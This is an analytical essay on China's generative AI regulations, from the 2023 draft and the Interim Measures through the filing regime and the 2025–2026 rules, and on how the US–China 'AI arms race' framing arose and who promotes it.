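The CAC, China's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the launch of ChatGPT. Huang, Toner and colleagues translated the draft for DigiChina as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The final text, the Interim Measures, followed in July. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces an English version by the website China Law Translate in its entry *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

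| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China (translators differ) | Using generative AI to serve the public in mainland China |
| Research not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Explicitly exempt |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve it in these respects |
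| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| "Core socialist values" | Output must reflect them | Providers and users must uphold them |
| User identity | Providers must obtain users' real identities | No such article; providers sign service agreements with registered users |
| Who must file | Every provider | Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
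| Penalties | Those in existing laws; where these are silent, warnings, suspension and fines of 10,000–100,000 yuan (about $1,500–15,000) | The same, without the fixed fine |

The accuracy rules changed most. No developer could guarantee that a language model's output was true, because such models sometimes invent facts, and nobody could check every page of text scraped from the internet. In July the regulators instead asked developers to try to make output and training data more accurate. They also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content, and added articles encouraging innovation and shared computing power.

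The political demands hardly changed. Both versions invoke the core socialist values, twelve official virtues that include patriotism and harmony, and both list forbidden content, starting with subversion. The regulators removed a catch-all ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, but added a ban on content that harms the nation's image. Dropping the article on real names was also a smaller concession than it looks. As Sheehan explains, an earlier regulation on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, audio and video) already required users to register under their real names, and it technically covered most generative AI.

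One apparent concession may be partly an effect of translation. In DigiChina's English, the draft applies to "research, development, and use" of generative AI products "and to the provision of services to the public", which sounds like two separate categories. The Chinese is 研发、利用生成式人工智能产品，面向中华人民共和国境内公众提供服务的. A single 的 closes the whole clause, so it most naturally describes one category, those who develop or use such products *to serve the public*. Lawyers at Covington read it this way in Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI*. On that reading, a university that trained a model and never released it was outside the rules from the start, and the July exemption made this explicit, although the regulators evidently thought it needed spelling out.

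Public debate and the involvement of other agencies may explain why the CAC retreated on accuracy. Sheehan described an unusually active debate that spring among Chinese scholars, companies and officials about how to keep control of content without stifling a young industry. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in signing the final version. They included the state planning agency and the science and industry ministries, which have their own reasons to want the industry to grow.

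### How reports of the draft went stale

The first reports mostly identified the document correctly as a draft. *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services* (Ye, 2023), a Reuters story from the day of release, called the measures a draft. A machine translation posted on LessWrong, *Cyberspace Administration of China draft of regulation*, kept the words "Draft for Comment" in the title.

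The text of the rules later changed, but the articles about the earlier version stayed online. Sheehan's paper, which warned that the accuracy requirement was a "potentially insurmountable hurdle", came out on 10 July 2023, the date AGORA gives for the enactment of the Interim Measures. Sheehan added a correction, but such corrections have limited effect because many readers keep a quotation and never return to its source.

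Databases can also become outdated. AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) describes the draft as "not yet enacted". The summary is based on a copy collected in October 2024, more than a year after the final rules took effect. The description is true of the draft, but someone who finds only that entry, and not AGORA's separate one for the Interim Measures, could conclude that China has no generative AI rules in force.

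Ding avoided the mistake by treating the draft as subject to change. In the June 2023 interview with *Asterisk* magazine, he pointed out that Chinese regulators often soften their drafts, as they had with the Cybersecurity Law's requirements to store data in China. He correctly predicted that the training data provisions would be relaxed and that the burden of controlling political content would stay.

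### From security assessment to launch

The Interim Measures contain only one sentence on what a company must file. Practice has added a good deal to it, and a company launching a chatbot in China now goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company works out whether the rules apply. Internal tools, unreleased research and services for foreign users only are outside them. A public service has to file if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover most general chatbots.
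2. It carries out a security assessment. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, describes thousands of test questions on subjects from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90 per cent of them "correctly". The training data goes through a similar screening.
3. It files twice. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the firm Fangda, the algorithm filing goes to the central CAC and the generative AI filing to the CAC's provincial office.
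4. It waits for the national regulator to complete the generative AI filing. In the early days some companies waited several months.
5. Once the service is online, it displays the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page.

An app that merely calls somebody else's filed model has an easier route, because it only registers with the local office.

Lawyers and analysts differ over whether this filing (备案) amounts to a licence. On paper it does not, because the Interim Measures use a different term for a licence. Article 23 tells providers to obtain an "administrative permit" where another law requires one. But Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, puts the scheme under "Authorisation, registration and licensing", and Sheehan writes of companies waiting for regulators to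 give them "the green light".

Companies waited months for the CAC to answer their filings, which would not have been necessary if it had to accept whatever they sent. For a public chatbot, filing works much like a licence, and calling it just "registration" makes it sound too easy. Calling it a "licence to develop AI" would overstate the requirement, since a company can train any model without filing as long as it doesn't offer the model to the mainland public.

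The list of filed services grew from 302 at the end of 2024, by Digital Policy Alert's count, to 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were on it by spring 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 on 31 October 2026, plus 955 apps registered locally. The regulator counts only completed filings, so the totals don't show how many companies it turned away or how many gave up.

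### Rules added in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have kept adding to the 2023 rules. Measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. On 20 March 2026 several agencies issued rules on ethics reviews, which require organisations to set up ethics committees if their AI work may pose ethical risks. Some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs a review by outside experts.

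The CAC and four other agencies followed on 10 April with rules for "anthropomorphic" services, such as AI companions. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The rules took effect on 15 July, as reported in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). *China's new AI rules*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the 2023 measures focused on content, algorithms and data, and gave little guidance on emotional dependence or AI agents.

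Like the Interim Measures, the companion rules changed between the draft and the final version. The CAC released a draft on 27 December 2025, which Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarised for English readers. The regulators excluded customer service bots and productivity tools from the final rules, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*. An accurate article about the draft was therefore a misleading guide to the law less than four months later.

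China has promised a general AI law but has not yet enacted one. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing the law that year, and in November 2026 officials were again promising to speed up the work, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). In the meantime, readers could easily mistake scholars' model laws for official bills, although there is no well-documented case of a Western outlet doing so. Chinese usage makes the mistake less likely. For example, one of the keywords on Caixin's report is 浙大版人工智能法, "the Zhejiang University version of the AI law", which leaves little doubt that the text isn't the government's. An English headline that shortened this to "China's draft AI law" would no longer show that the text is unofficial.

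### The claim that the rules would cripple Chinese AI

In Ding's *Asterisk* interview, the interviewer mentioned seeing "a lot of discussion" of how the draft could cripple Chinese laboratories. The best-known article on the subject, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding in *Foreign Affairs* (2023), was more careful. It said China's approach "could prove a real impediment" to its companies. The article disputed the fear in Washington that American rules would let China take the lead. It argued that Chinese models were two or three years behind and that Chinese developers already worked under much tighter restrictions than American ones.

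The authors had reasons besides regulation for expecting the gap to last. Chinese laboratories relied heavily on research published abroad and depended on American chips. Among the Chinese models whose hardware the authors could identify, 17 used Nvidia chips and three used Chinese ones. Some reported successes also had little substance. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese system from 2021, had impressed *Forbes* because it had ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers a model learns) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but its developers had reached that total by combining several models.

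Censorship made developers' work harder, because blocking forbidden subjects also blocks many harmless ones. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't even allowed to count to ten, because "eight" and "nine" recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989.

The forecast about the gap turned out badly. DeepSeek's models shook American technology stocks in early 2025, and Sheehan wrote in June 2026 that China had "largely caught up" over four years in which it had the world's most burdensome AI regulations, though he added that American companies had since regained some of their advantage. The narrower claim about regulation was more accurate. The testing requirements delayed launches at first, and some companies gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses, much as Ding had expected. Arcesati and Creemers also recorded the burden, which Arcesati called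 "cumbersome". The accuracy rule that most alarmed foreign readers never came into force in its April form, so nobody can know what effect it would have had.

Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without the rules. Sheehan attributes their success mainly to researchers, capital and computing power rather than to the rules, though he thinks the style of regulation limited the damage. Chinese officials call that style "small, fast, flexible". They issue narrow rules quickly and leave many details to technical standards, which companies help to write.

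Regulation may affect how widely Chinese businesses use AI more than how good the best models are. Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* lists regulatory obstacles among the things holding back adoption, and DeepSeek's success is weak evidence against that.

### The claim that China hardly regulates

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, made the opposite claim most plainly in 2021, when he said that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." Toner, Xiao and Ding quote him alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, who warned the US Senate in May 2023 that regulation could slow American industry and let China or someone else move faster. In May 2026 Donald Trump called off the signing of an order on AI testing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Only Schmidt was describing China. Altman and Trump were making the racing argument against regulation,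 which could hold even if China regulated heavily.

Schmidt's remark was already doubtful as a description of China. Chinese authorities were cracking down on the big technology platforms in 2021, and the CAC released its draft rules on recommendation algorithms that August. Schmidt could have replied that no binding national rules on algorithms existed until the last day of the year, but that reply has long been out of date. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations in China now. The absence of a general AI law can hide this from outsiders, but Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a Chinese law firm's overview of the separate rules, describes the system as basically in place.

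The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that China's AI rules look strict but that the authorities enforce them leniently because they want the industry to grow. She thinks this may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage while leaving dangers unaddressed. If she is right, the number of regulations is a poor measure of how tightly China controls AI.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the Chinese government was actively enforcing its rules. By July, the first phase of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The bulletin's January issue reported an appeal in what it called the country's first case of an AI service provider receiving a criminal sentence over obscene content.

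But 14,000 is more than six times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by the end of October. They cannot all have been missing a filing, and "dealt with" (处置) could mean anything from a warning to removal. Even so, the number suggests that many products had been breaking some rule for a while before anyone acted, which fits Zhang's account. Most likely, the authorities control well-known chatbots and political content strictly and everything else much more loosely.

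### Who shapes the rules

In 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer called China's regulations a "wake up call" and warned against letting a rival "write the rules of the road". He treated the regulations as a bid for global leadership in governing AI.

Sheehan's 2023 paper gives good reasons to doubt that. A country trying to set the world's AI rules would hardly have started with recommendation algorithms, which were not a major subject in the international debate. China's regulation on them doesn't contain the term "artificial intelligence". Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act once it was finished, but the Act was slow, so China went ahead. Sheehan concludes that global leadership is a "nice-to-have" for Chinese officials.

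He describes rulemaking as a funnel with four layers, though ideas also travel back up. Something happens in the world; the Party defines it as a problem based on its ideology; scholars, journalists and companies argue about solutions; and the bureaucracies write the text. The worker protections in the 2021 algorithm rules, for example, came from academics and reporters who had documented how delivery apps pushed drivers into dangerous conditions. The term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent, which wanted a less alarming name than "deepfakes".

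Sheehan ranks control of information first among the Party's aims, but argues that readers who see only the censorship will miss rules on price discrimination, working hours and addiction that other governments might want to study.

### A count that seems to show loosening

*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, November 2026) tried to measure the direction of Chinese AI policy instead of arguing from examples. It compared pairs of paragraphs, one from an earlier policy document and one from a later one, and asked whether both belonged to the same policy and, if so, whether the later paragraph continued, expanded, restricted or reversed that policy. Experts labelled 1,000 pairs from all areas of Chinese policy. The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, on those labels and ran it on AI-related documents from 1980 to 2024.

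The model sorted 65,311 pairs from the years under Xi. It classed 1,147 as expansions, 86 as restrictions, 18 as reversals and 3,109 as continuations, and the remaining 93 per cent as unrelated. Chang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI policy has not been the steady tightening "often portrayed in Western media", though they name no outlet that portrayed it that way.

The totals of 1,147 expansions and 86 restrictions depend on how the codebook defines those labels. "Expansion" covers more resources and wider reach but also more obligations and stricter requirements, while "restriction" includes *relaxing* obligations. A new subsidy and a new censorship duty would both count as expansions, and the softening of the generative AI rules between April and July 2023 would count as a restriction. So the totals show that AI policy grew, not that it became more permissive, and they are compatible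 with a great deal of tightening. The few restrictions and reversals are evidence against the idea that every change went the same way.

The individual labels are also uncertain. The model agreed with the experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate. When both experts chose among continuation, expansion and restriction, they picked the same label in 7 of 20 cases. Unrelated pairs are so common that if the model wrongly marked 1 per cent of them as expansions, those errors would account for about 600 of the 1,147. Nearly 95 per cent of the Xi-era pairs came from the provinces, where change was much rarer than in national documents. The data also stop before the rules of 2025 and 2026.

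Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that China's AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong the country's leaders think its technology and economy are. This account is more useful than one of steady tightening. The retreat of July 2023 fits the pattern, since Chinese models were then well behind American ones.

### Social credit

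The most famous misreading of Chinese regulation is about social credit, a system that uses little AI. In a speech on 4 October 2018 Mike Pence, then the US vice-president, said that China's rulers aimed to introduce an "Orwellian" system by 2020, built on a "Social Credit Score". The State Council's 2014 outline for social credit did not plan a single score for every citizen, and no such score ever existed. Some cities did run pilots that gave residents points, the best known being in Rongcheng, Shandong province, and the payments company Ant offered an optional commercial score. But most of the national system consists of records on companies and official blacklists. Punishments can be harsh, but they follow from a specific offence rather than a running total. People on the courts' blacklist for defying judgments, for example, can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. The European Union's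 AI Act, which doesn't mention China, has since February 2025 banned social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to penalties in unrelated parts of life. A European city that copied Rongcheng's points system could therefore break the law.

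## Whether misreading produced the "AI arms race" framing

The claim that China and the United States are in an AI arms race was rare in 2015 and common by the end of 2018. Several English accounts exaggerated China's 2017 AI plan, so misreading may have produced the framing. Three questions can test this explanation. Did the framing exist before the plan? Did its promoters rely on a wrong translation, even though DigiChina had published a careful one within two weeks of the plan's release? Would a full and accurate reading have led them to a different conclusion?

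### Before and after July 2017

The phrase "AI arms race" is older than the plan, but few people used it at first. In their November 2018 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding found fewer than 300 Google results for the phrase from before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. Google's totals are rough, and they include uses by people who objected to the phrase, as these three did. But those flaws are unlikely to account for a rise of more than 160-fold.

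An early use of the phrase came in July 2015, when AI researchers published an open letter against autonomous weapons that warned of "a military AI arms race" without singling out China or any other country. Concern about China was in print by February 2017, when John Markoff and Matthew Rosenberg reported in the New York Times article *China's Intelligent Weaponry Gets Smarter* that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the AI needed for future wars. The State Council also thought a contest was already under way, since it opened the plan by describing other countries' rush to publish AI strategies.

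A remark by Vladimir Putin could also have spread the phrase in late 2017, alongside the plan. On 1 September he told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and readers didn't need a China specialist to understand him.

In Transformer's 2026 investigation of industry lobbying, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race with China to 2017 and begins the story with the plan. The fears did start that year, but some months before the plan. The plan made them much easier to cite because it was an official document with a deadline. In *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, Hass and Balin wrote in January 2019 that public statements and national plans from both governments had "reinforced" a zero-sum framing, and that seems the right word. By the end of that year, the Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang had said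 in a televised debate that America was potentially "losing the AI arms race to China", a remark Alexander Pascal and Tim Hwang quoted in a *Foreign Policy* article reposted by the Carnegie Endowment.

### What the promoters had read

Eric Schmidt is the clearest case of someone who used the plan and got it wrong. When he spoke in November 2017, DigiChina's translation had been public for three months. It keeps the "some" that he dropped, and the word "dominate" doesn't appear in its goals. He was therefore paraphrasing, either freely or from memory, and wasn't misled by a bad translation.

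Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in China, could read Chinese sources without a translation. His book *AI Superpowers* (2018) argued that China would soon match or overtake the United States. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought Lee described Chinese companies very well but drew the wrong conclusions about national power. Lee believed that the hard research was mostly finished, so the advantage would pass to whoever had the most data and the most driven entrepreneurs. They replied that deep learning was still advancing through many smaller innovations, and that data about Chinese shoppers would be little help with military AI. They also thought Lee overrated state projects. One Chinese semiconductor fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, though other analysts had cited it as a $150 billion fund and a sign of strength.

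Lee warned against arms race thinking in the book's last chapter, but The Economist summed up the book with the headline "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail".

Sam Altman reportedly made a much more specific claim without citing any document. According to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, Altman began telling US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When the officials asked for a source, according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Altman answered, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that American intelligence agencies found no evidence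 of such a programme.

Altman may have started claiming that China had an AGI project before the plan appeared, but the timing matters little because no translation of the plan could have supported the claim. The nearest thing in the plan to an AGI project is a line in a list of research topics.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and Schmidt chaired, gave the framing official weight in 2021. Its members warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." As Transformer recounts, they asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. They also wrote that they took seriously China's ambition to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. The State Council never named the United States in the plan, but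 it admitted that China was behind and wanted to reach the top level, so it presumably hoped to pass whoever was ahead. The commissioners' inference is therefore fairly reasonable, though disputed, but they stated it as a known ambition.

The same inference reappeared in March 2025, when OpenAI's submission to the White House described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The 2030 date almost certainly comes from the 2017 AI plan.

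### The call for an AGI programme

In November 2024, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

The idea of such a programme came from Silicon Valley. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might run one, people there had discussed it for years before the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner brought it to a wider audience. In a June 2024 essay, he argued that the survival of the free world was at stake. But even he wrote of what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI", which concedes that the Party had not yet done so.

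On the day the commission released its report, the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed it in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The report, which has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that America race to build it. Lovely found nothing in it to support Helberg's statement, and Helberg did not reply to a request for comment. Lovely also found elementary mistakes. The report refers to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, calls OpenAI a model, and defines AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest human minds.

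Lovely compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles. New intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

Lovely was right about the missing evidence. An unsupported claim can still be true, as Lovely acknowledged, but a commissioner who had good evidence would surely have put it in the report. Lovely's own reading of the 2017 AI plan was less careful. To show that Chinese ambitions were ordinary, Lovely used the 1 trillion yuan target for the core AI industry and left out the target for related industries, which is ten times as large. (Lovely also worked from DigiChina's "the world's primary AI innovation center", one of the stronger English versions of the 2030 goal, and still saw no bid for superintelligence in it. So the wording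 of the translation doesn't seem to settle what people conclude.)

The writer Gwern replied on LessWrong by relaying the impressions of Steve Hsu, who has long believed in China's scientific rise and had recently met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. According to Gwern, Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project and no interest in an AI arms race, partly because people there were quietly confident of catching up a few years after any breakthrough. One traveller's impressions are weak evidence, but these count for more because they go against what Hsu used to argue.

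Gwern also asked what the United States would do after winning. If it reached AGI a year before China and demonstrated it, China would learn that AGI was possible and start racing in earnest. The United States would then have a year to respond, and Gwern doubted that anyone advocating a race had a plan for that year.

Two of the commissioners defended the idea in an interview with Axios in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's success. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed it, said AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed". He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than anyone thought. Randall Schriver, the vice-chair, was more worried about complacency than a lack of regulation.

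This argument from precaution isn't foolish, since intelligence agencies do miss things. But neither commissioner cited a Chinese document, and a better translation of one would give someone who holds this position no reason to abandon it.

### What a full reading would have changed

Few of the plan's translators, who were its closest readers in 2017, ended up endorsing the "arms race" framing. Elsa Kania, who took the plan's military passages more seriously than the others did, argued in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) that AI might affect security much more widely than through weapons, for example if automation destroyed enough jobs to destabilise a country. In CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz did predict arms races, but he expected many of them, among many countries and some violent groups, and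 thought the usual picture of a face-off between America and China was wrong.

Close reading did not reassure these experts about China, though. Paul Triolo, another of the translators, called the April 2025 Politburo readout "game on for AI supremacy". That year he also argued, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, that America's aggressive approach could set off a conflict. He apparently believes both that the competition is real and that racing is a bad response to it.

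The chip controls of October 2022 are harder to reconcile with the view that better reading would have prevented the race. Transformer, citing a report by WIRED, traces much of the work behind them to officials who had spent time at CSET, which publishes translations of Chinese policy documents. Few American officials are likely to have had better access to accurate English texts. According to Transformer, these officials were persuaded by their beliefs that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would keep a lasting advantage. Someone with those beliefs about the technology can understand AI Plus correctly and still want to slow China down.

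Anyone who read the 2017 AI plan in full would have found no support for Schmidt's word "dominate" or for talk of a Chinese AGI project, and would have seen the pages where China admits its weaknesses. They would also have found passages on international competition and civil-military integration that an alarmed reader could have quoted accurately.

### The framing since 2022

Successive American administrations have treated AI as a race but defined winning differently. Under Joe Biden, the aim was to stop China from reaching AGI first, and Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, wanted "as large a lead as possible". Several of Donald Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, and David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, thinks America wins if the world runs on American technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race "to achieve global dominance"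 in AI. Dominance is therefore the stated aim of the United States, although the word has no basis in China's 2030 goal.

The "AI arms race" framing probably doesn't depend on the wording of any Chinese text, since the goal of the supposed race can change from superintelligence to market share. US officials have also used the framing to support opposite policies. Biden's used it to justify controls on chip exports, while Trump's have used it to argue against regulation and for selling some Nvidia chips to China.

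In September 2026 the "arms race" framing featured in a public debate about slowing AI down. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that the United States was leading China and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who was leading the industry's call for a managed pace, said that America could slow down only to the extent that China could not catch up, according to *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026). That article, from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), summarises the Guardian's *China bogeyman looms large over American firms’ AI doomsday scenario* (2026). But Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, argued in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (2026) that the two countries should make safety a shared priority, a few days before Trump was due to discuss AI with Xi at the White House.

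### Who gains from the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made the best-known case against the framing in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this with approval and likens the technology companies to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats, had privileged information and stood to gain from rivalry. In September 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that there was a race to AGI, but that it was between American companies.

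Liu's investigation for Transformer documents how companies have used the arms race story. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and cites it in support of every policy the company wants, including looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the method as an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

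This shows that the story is useful to companies, but not that they invented it or disbelieve it. Liu accepts that some advocates are sincere.

Commercial interests can also lead companies either to promote the race framing or to resist it. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed tighter chip controls, and in 2018 its president called fears of a Chinese lead "grounded in hysteria". Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, calls the controls "misguided". Anthropic has, according to 观察者网, spent millions of dollars lobbying for more regulation, but it opposes any policy that it thinks would let China catch up. A company's interests are a better guide to which policy it will link to the race than to whether it believes there is one.

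The critics' evidence is also less plentiful than the number of publications suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a co-author of the academic paper on which Liu based the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and his earlier one. (To Liu's credit, the article discloses that Transformer's main funder also paid for work at CSET and RAND, two of the organisations that Liu thinks shaped Biden's strategy.)

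Some critics rely on doubtful translations of their own. Liu writes that the Chinese term for AGI is "less loaded" than the English one. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* goes further and explains tongyong (通用) as "something widely spread for use". But the word means "for general use", and the state press has defined the full term as human-like AI.

In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney, also of Cambridge, argues that American talk of an AI arms race draws on old racial rhetoric about an Asian threat and on the idea of a clash of civilisations. If so, people may accept claims about China on less evidence than they would require for similar claims about France. That might help explain why Reuters published Helberg's statement without challenging it. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the officials who heard Altman's story asked for a source, checked the claim and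 rejected it. Even if racial rhetoric makes the threat sound worse, that doesn't show there is no threat.

### The case that the race is real

Defenders of the framing can quote the State Council's language of competition, the plan's chapter on civil-military integration, and army officers' essays on how AGI might change war. Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" is therefore too strong for competition in general, though it is much more accurate for the story he had in mind, about superintelligence and permanent dominance.

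Some defenders of the "arms race" framing have also thought hard about the dangers of such a race. The political scientist Graham Allison, who worked with a technology industry leader on the question, argued in The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* that AI was an "existential priority" for the Party. He also asked there what an unconstrained arms race might lead to.

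The history of China's military modernisation supports the arms race framing better than the plan does. In an arms race, each side reacts to the other, and The Ideas Letter describes such a sequence, although it aims to show how much the race framing hides. The 1991 Gulf War convinced Chinese commanders that they were decades behind, and the leadership ordered them to prepare for high-tech warfare. The capture of an American spy plane in 2001 and Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 added to the pressure, and China built its own satellite navigation system and expanded its cyber forces. China's military AI programme looks like a continuation of this, so it is at least defensible to call the military part of the competition an arms race.

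The gap between the two countries' models is also narrow. Abiri reports that it fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. In 2026 Altman told CNBC that Chinese companies were "near the frontier" in some areas, as reported in eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'*. Hawks conclude that America can't risk slowing down, while Abiri concludes that no lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safety rules.

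Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, reports for an Austrian news site that China's leading AI companies want to overtake the United States whatever it takes. But the article's introduction also claims that China treats loss of control as a purely American problem and is pooling all its strength to take the lead. The first claim is contradicted by Chinese regulators' own safety framework, which lists AI seizing control from humans among its risks. The second is hard to reconcile with the government's decision to leave computing power scattered among rival companies.

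Could there be a race whatever the documents say? Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the reasoning of those who think so, which they call the "dominance doctrine". It has four steps:

1. AI systems become good enough to do AI research themselves.
2. Progress then speeds up, so even a small lead keeps growing.
3. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, or defences against nuclear missiles.
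4. The leader can then disarm its rivals at little cost and stop them from catching up.

If every step of this argument is right, each government has a reason to race even if the other has published nothing. The absence of AGI from AI Plus would then be no reassurance, because China could change course in a week. Abiri's figures don't refute the argument, since the doctrine predicts a lasting lead only once AI does the research. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage in which even Ó hÉigeartaigh grants that AI might at some point let the leader make its advantage permanent.

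The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Rendall and colleagues think that a race would make this less likely, because both sides would have less time for safety and less reason to share what they learned. The doctrine explains why a government might race, but it can't show that China is racing. Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that China was not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They didn't think America had been consistent either, since it had repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips.

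Companies in both countries are in an AI race, and the two armed forces are competing as well. But there is no good evidence that the Chinese state is racing to AGI.

### Whether the framing makes itself true

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that China will start racing because America insists that it already is, as do Rendall and colleagues. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar argument in *Beyond the AI Race*. Xiao writes that when two governments assume that one side's gain is the other's loss, each starts to see the other's precautions as hostile moves and could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack.

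This has partly happened with chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls provoke Chinese retaliation, followed by harsher measures. The Ideas Letter quotes a popular Chinese post that celebrated DeepSeek as a "demon-revealing mirror" held up to American hegemony. China has since limited purchases of the American chips it is allowed to buy, to protect its own chipmakers.

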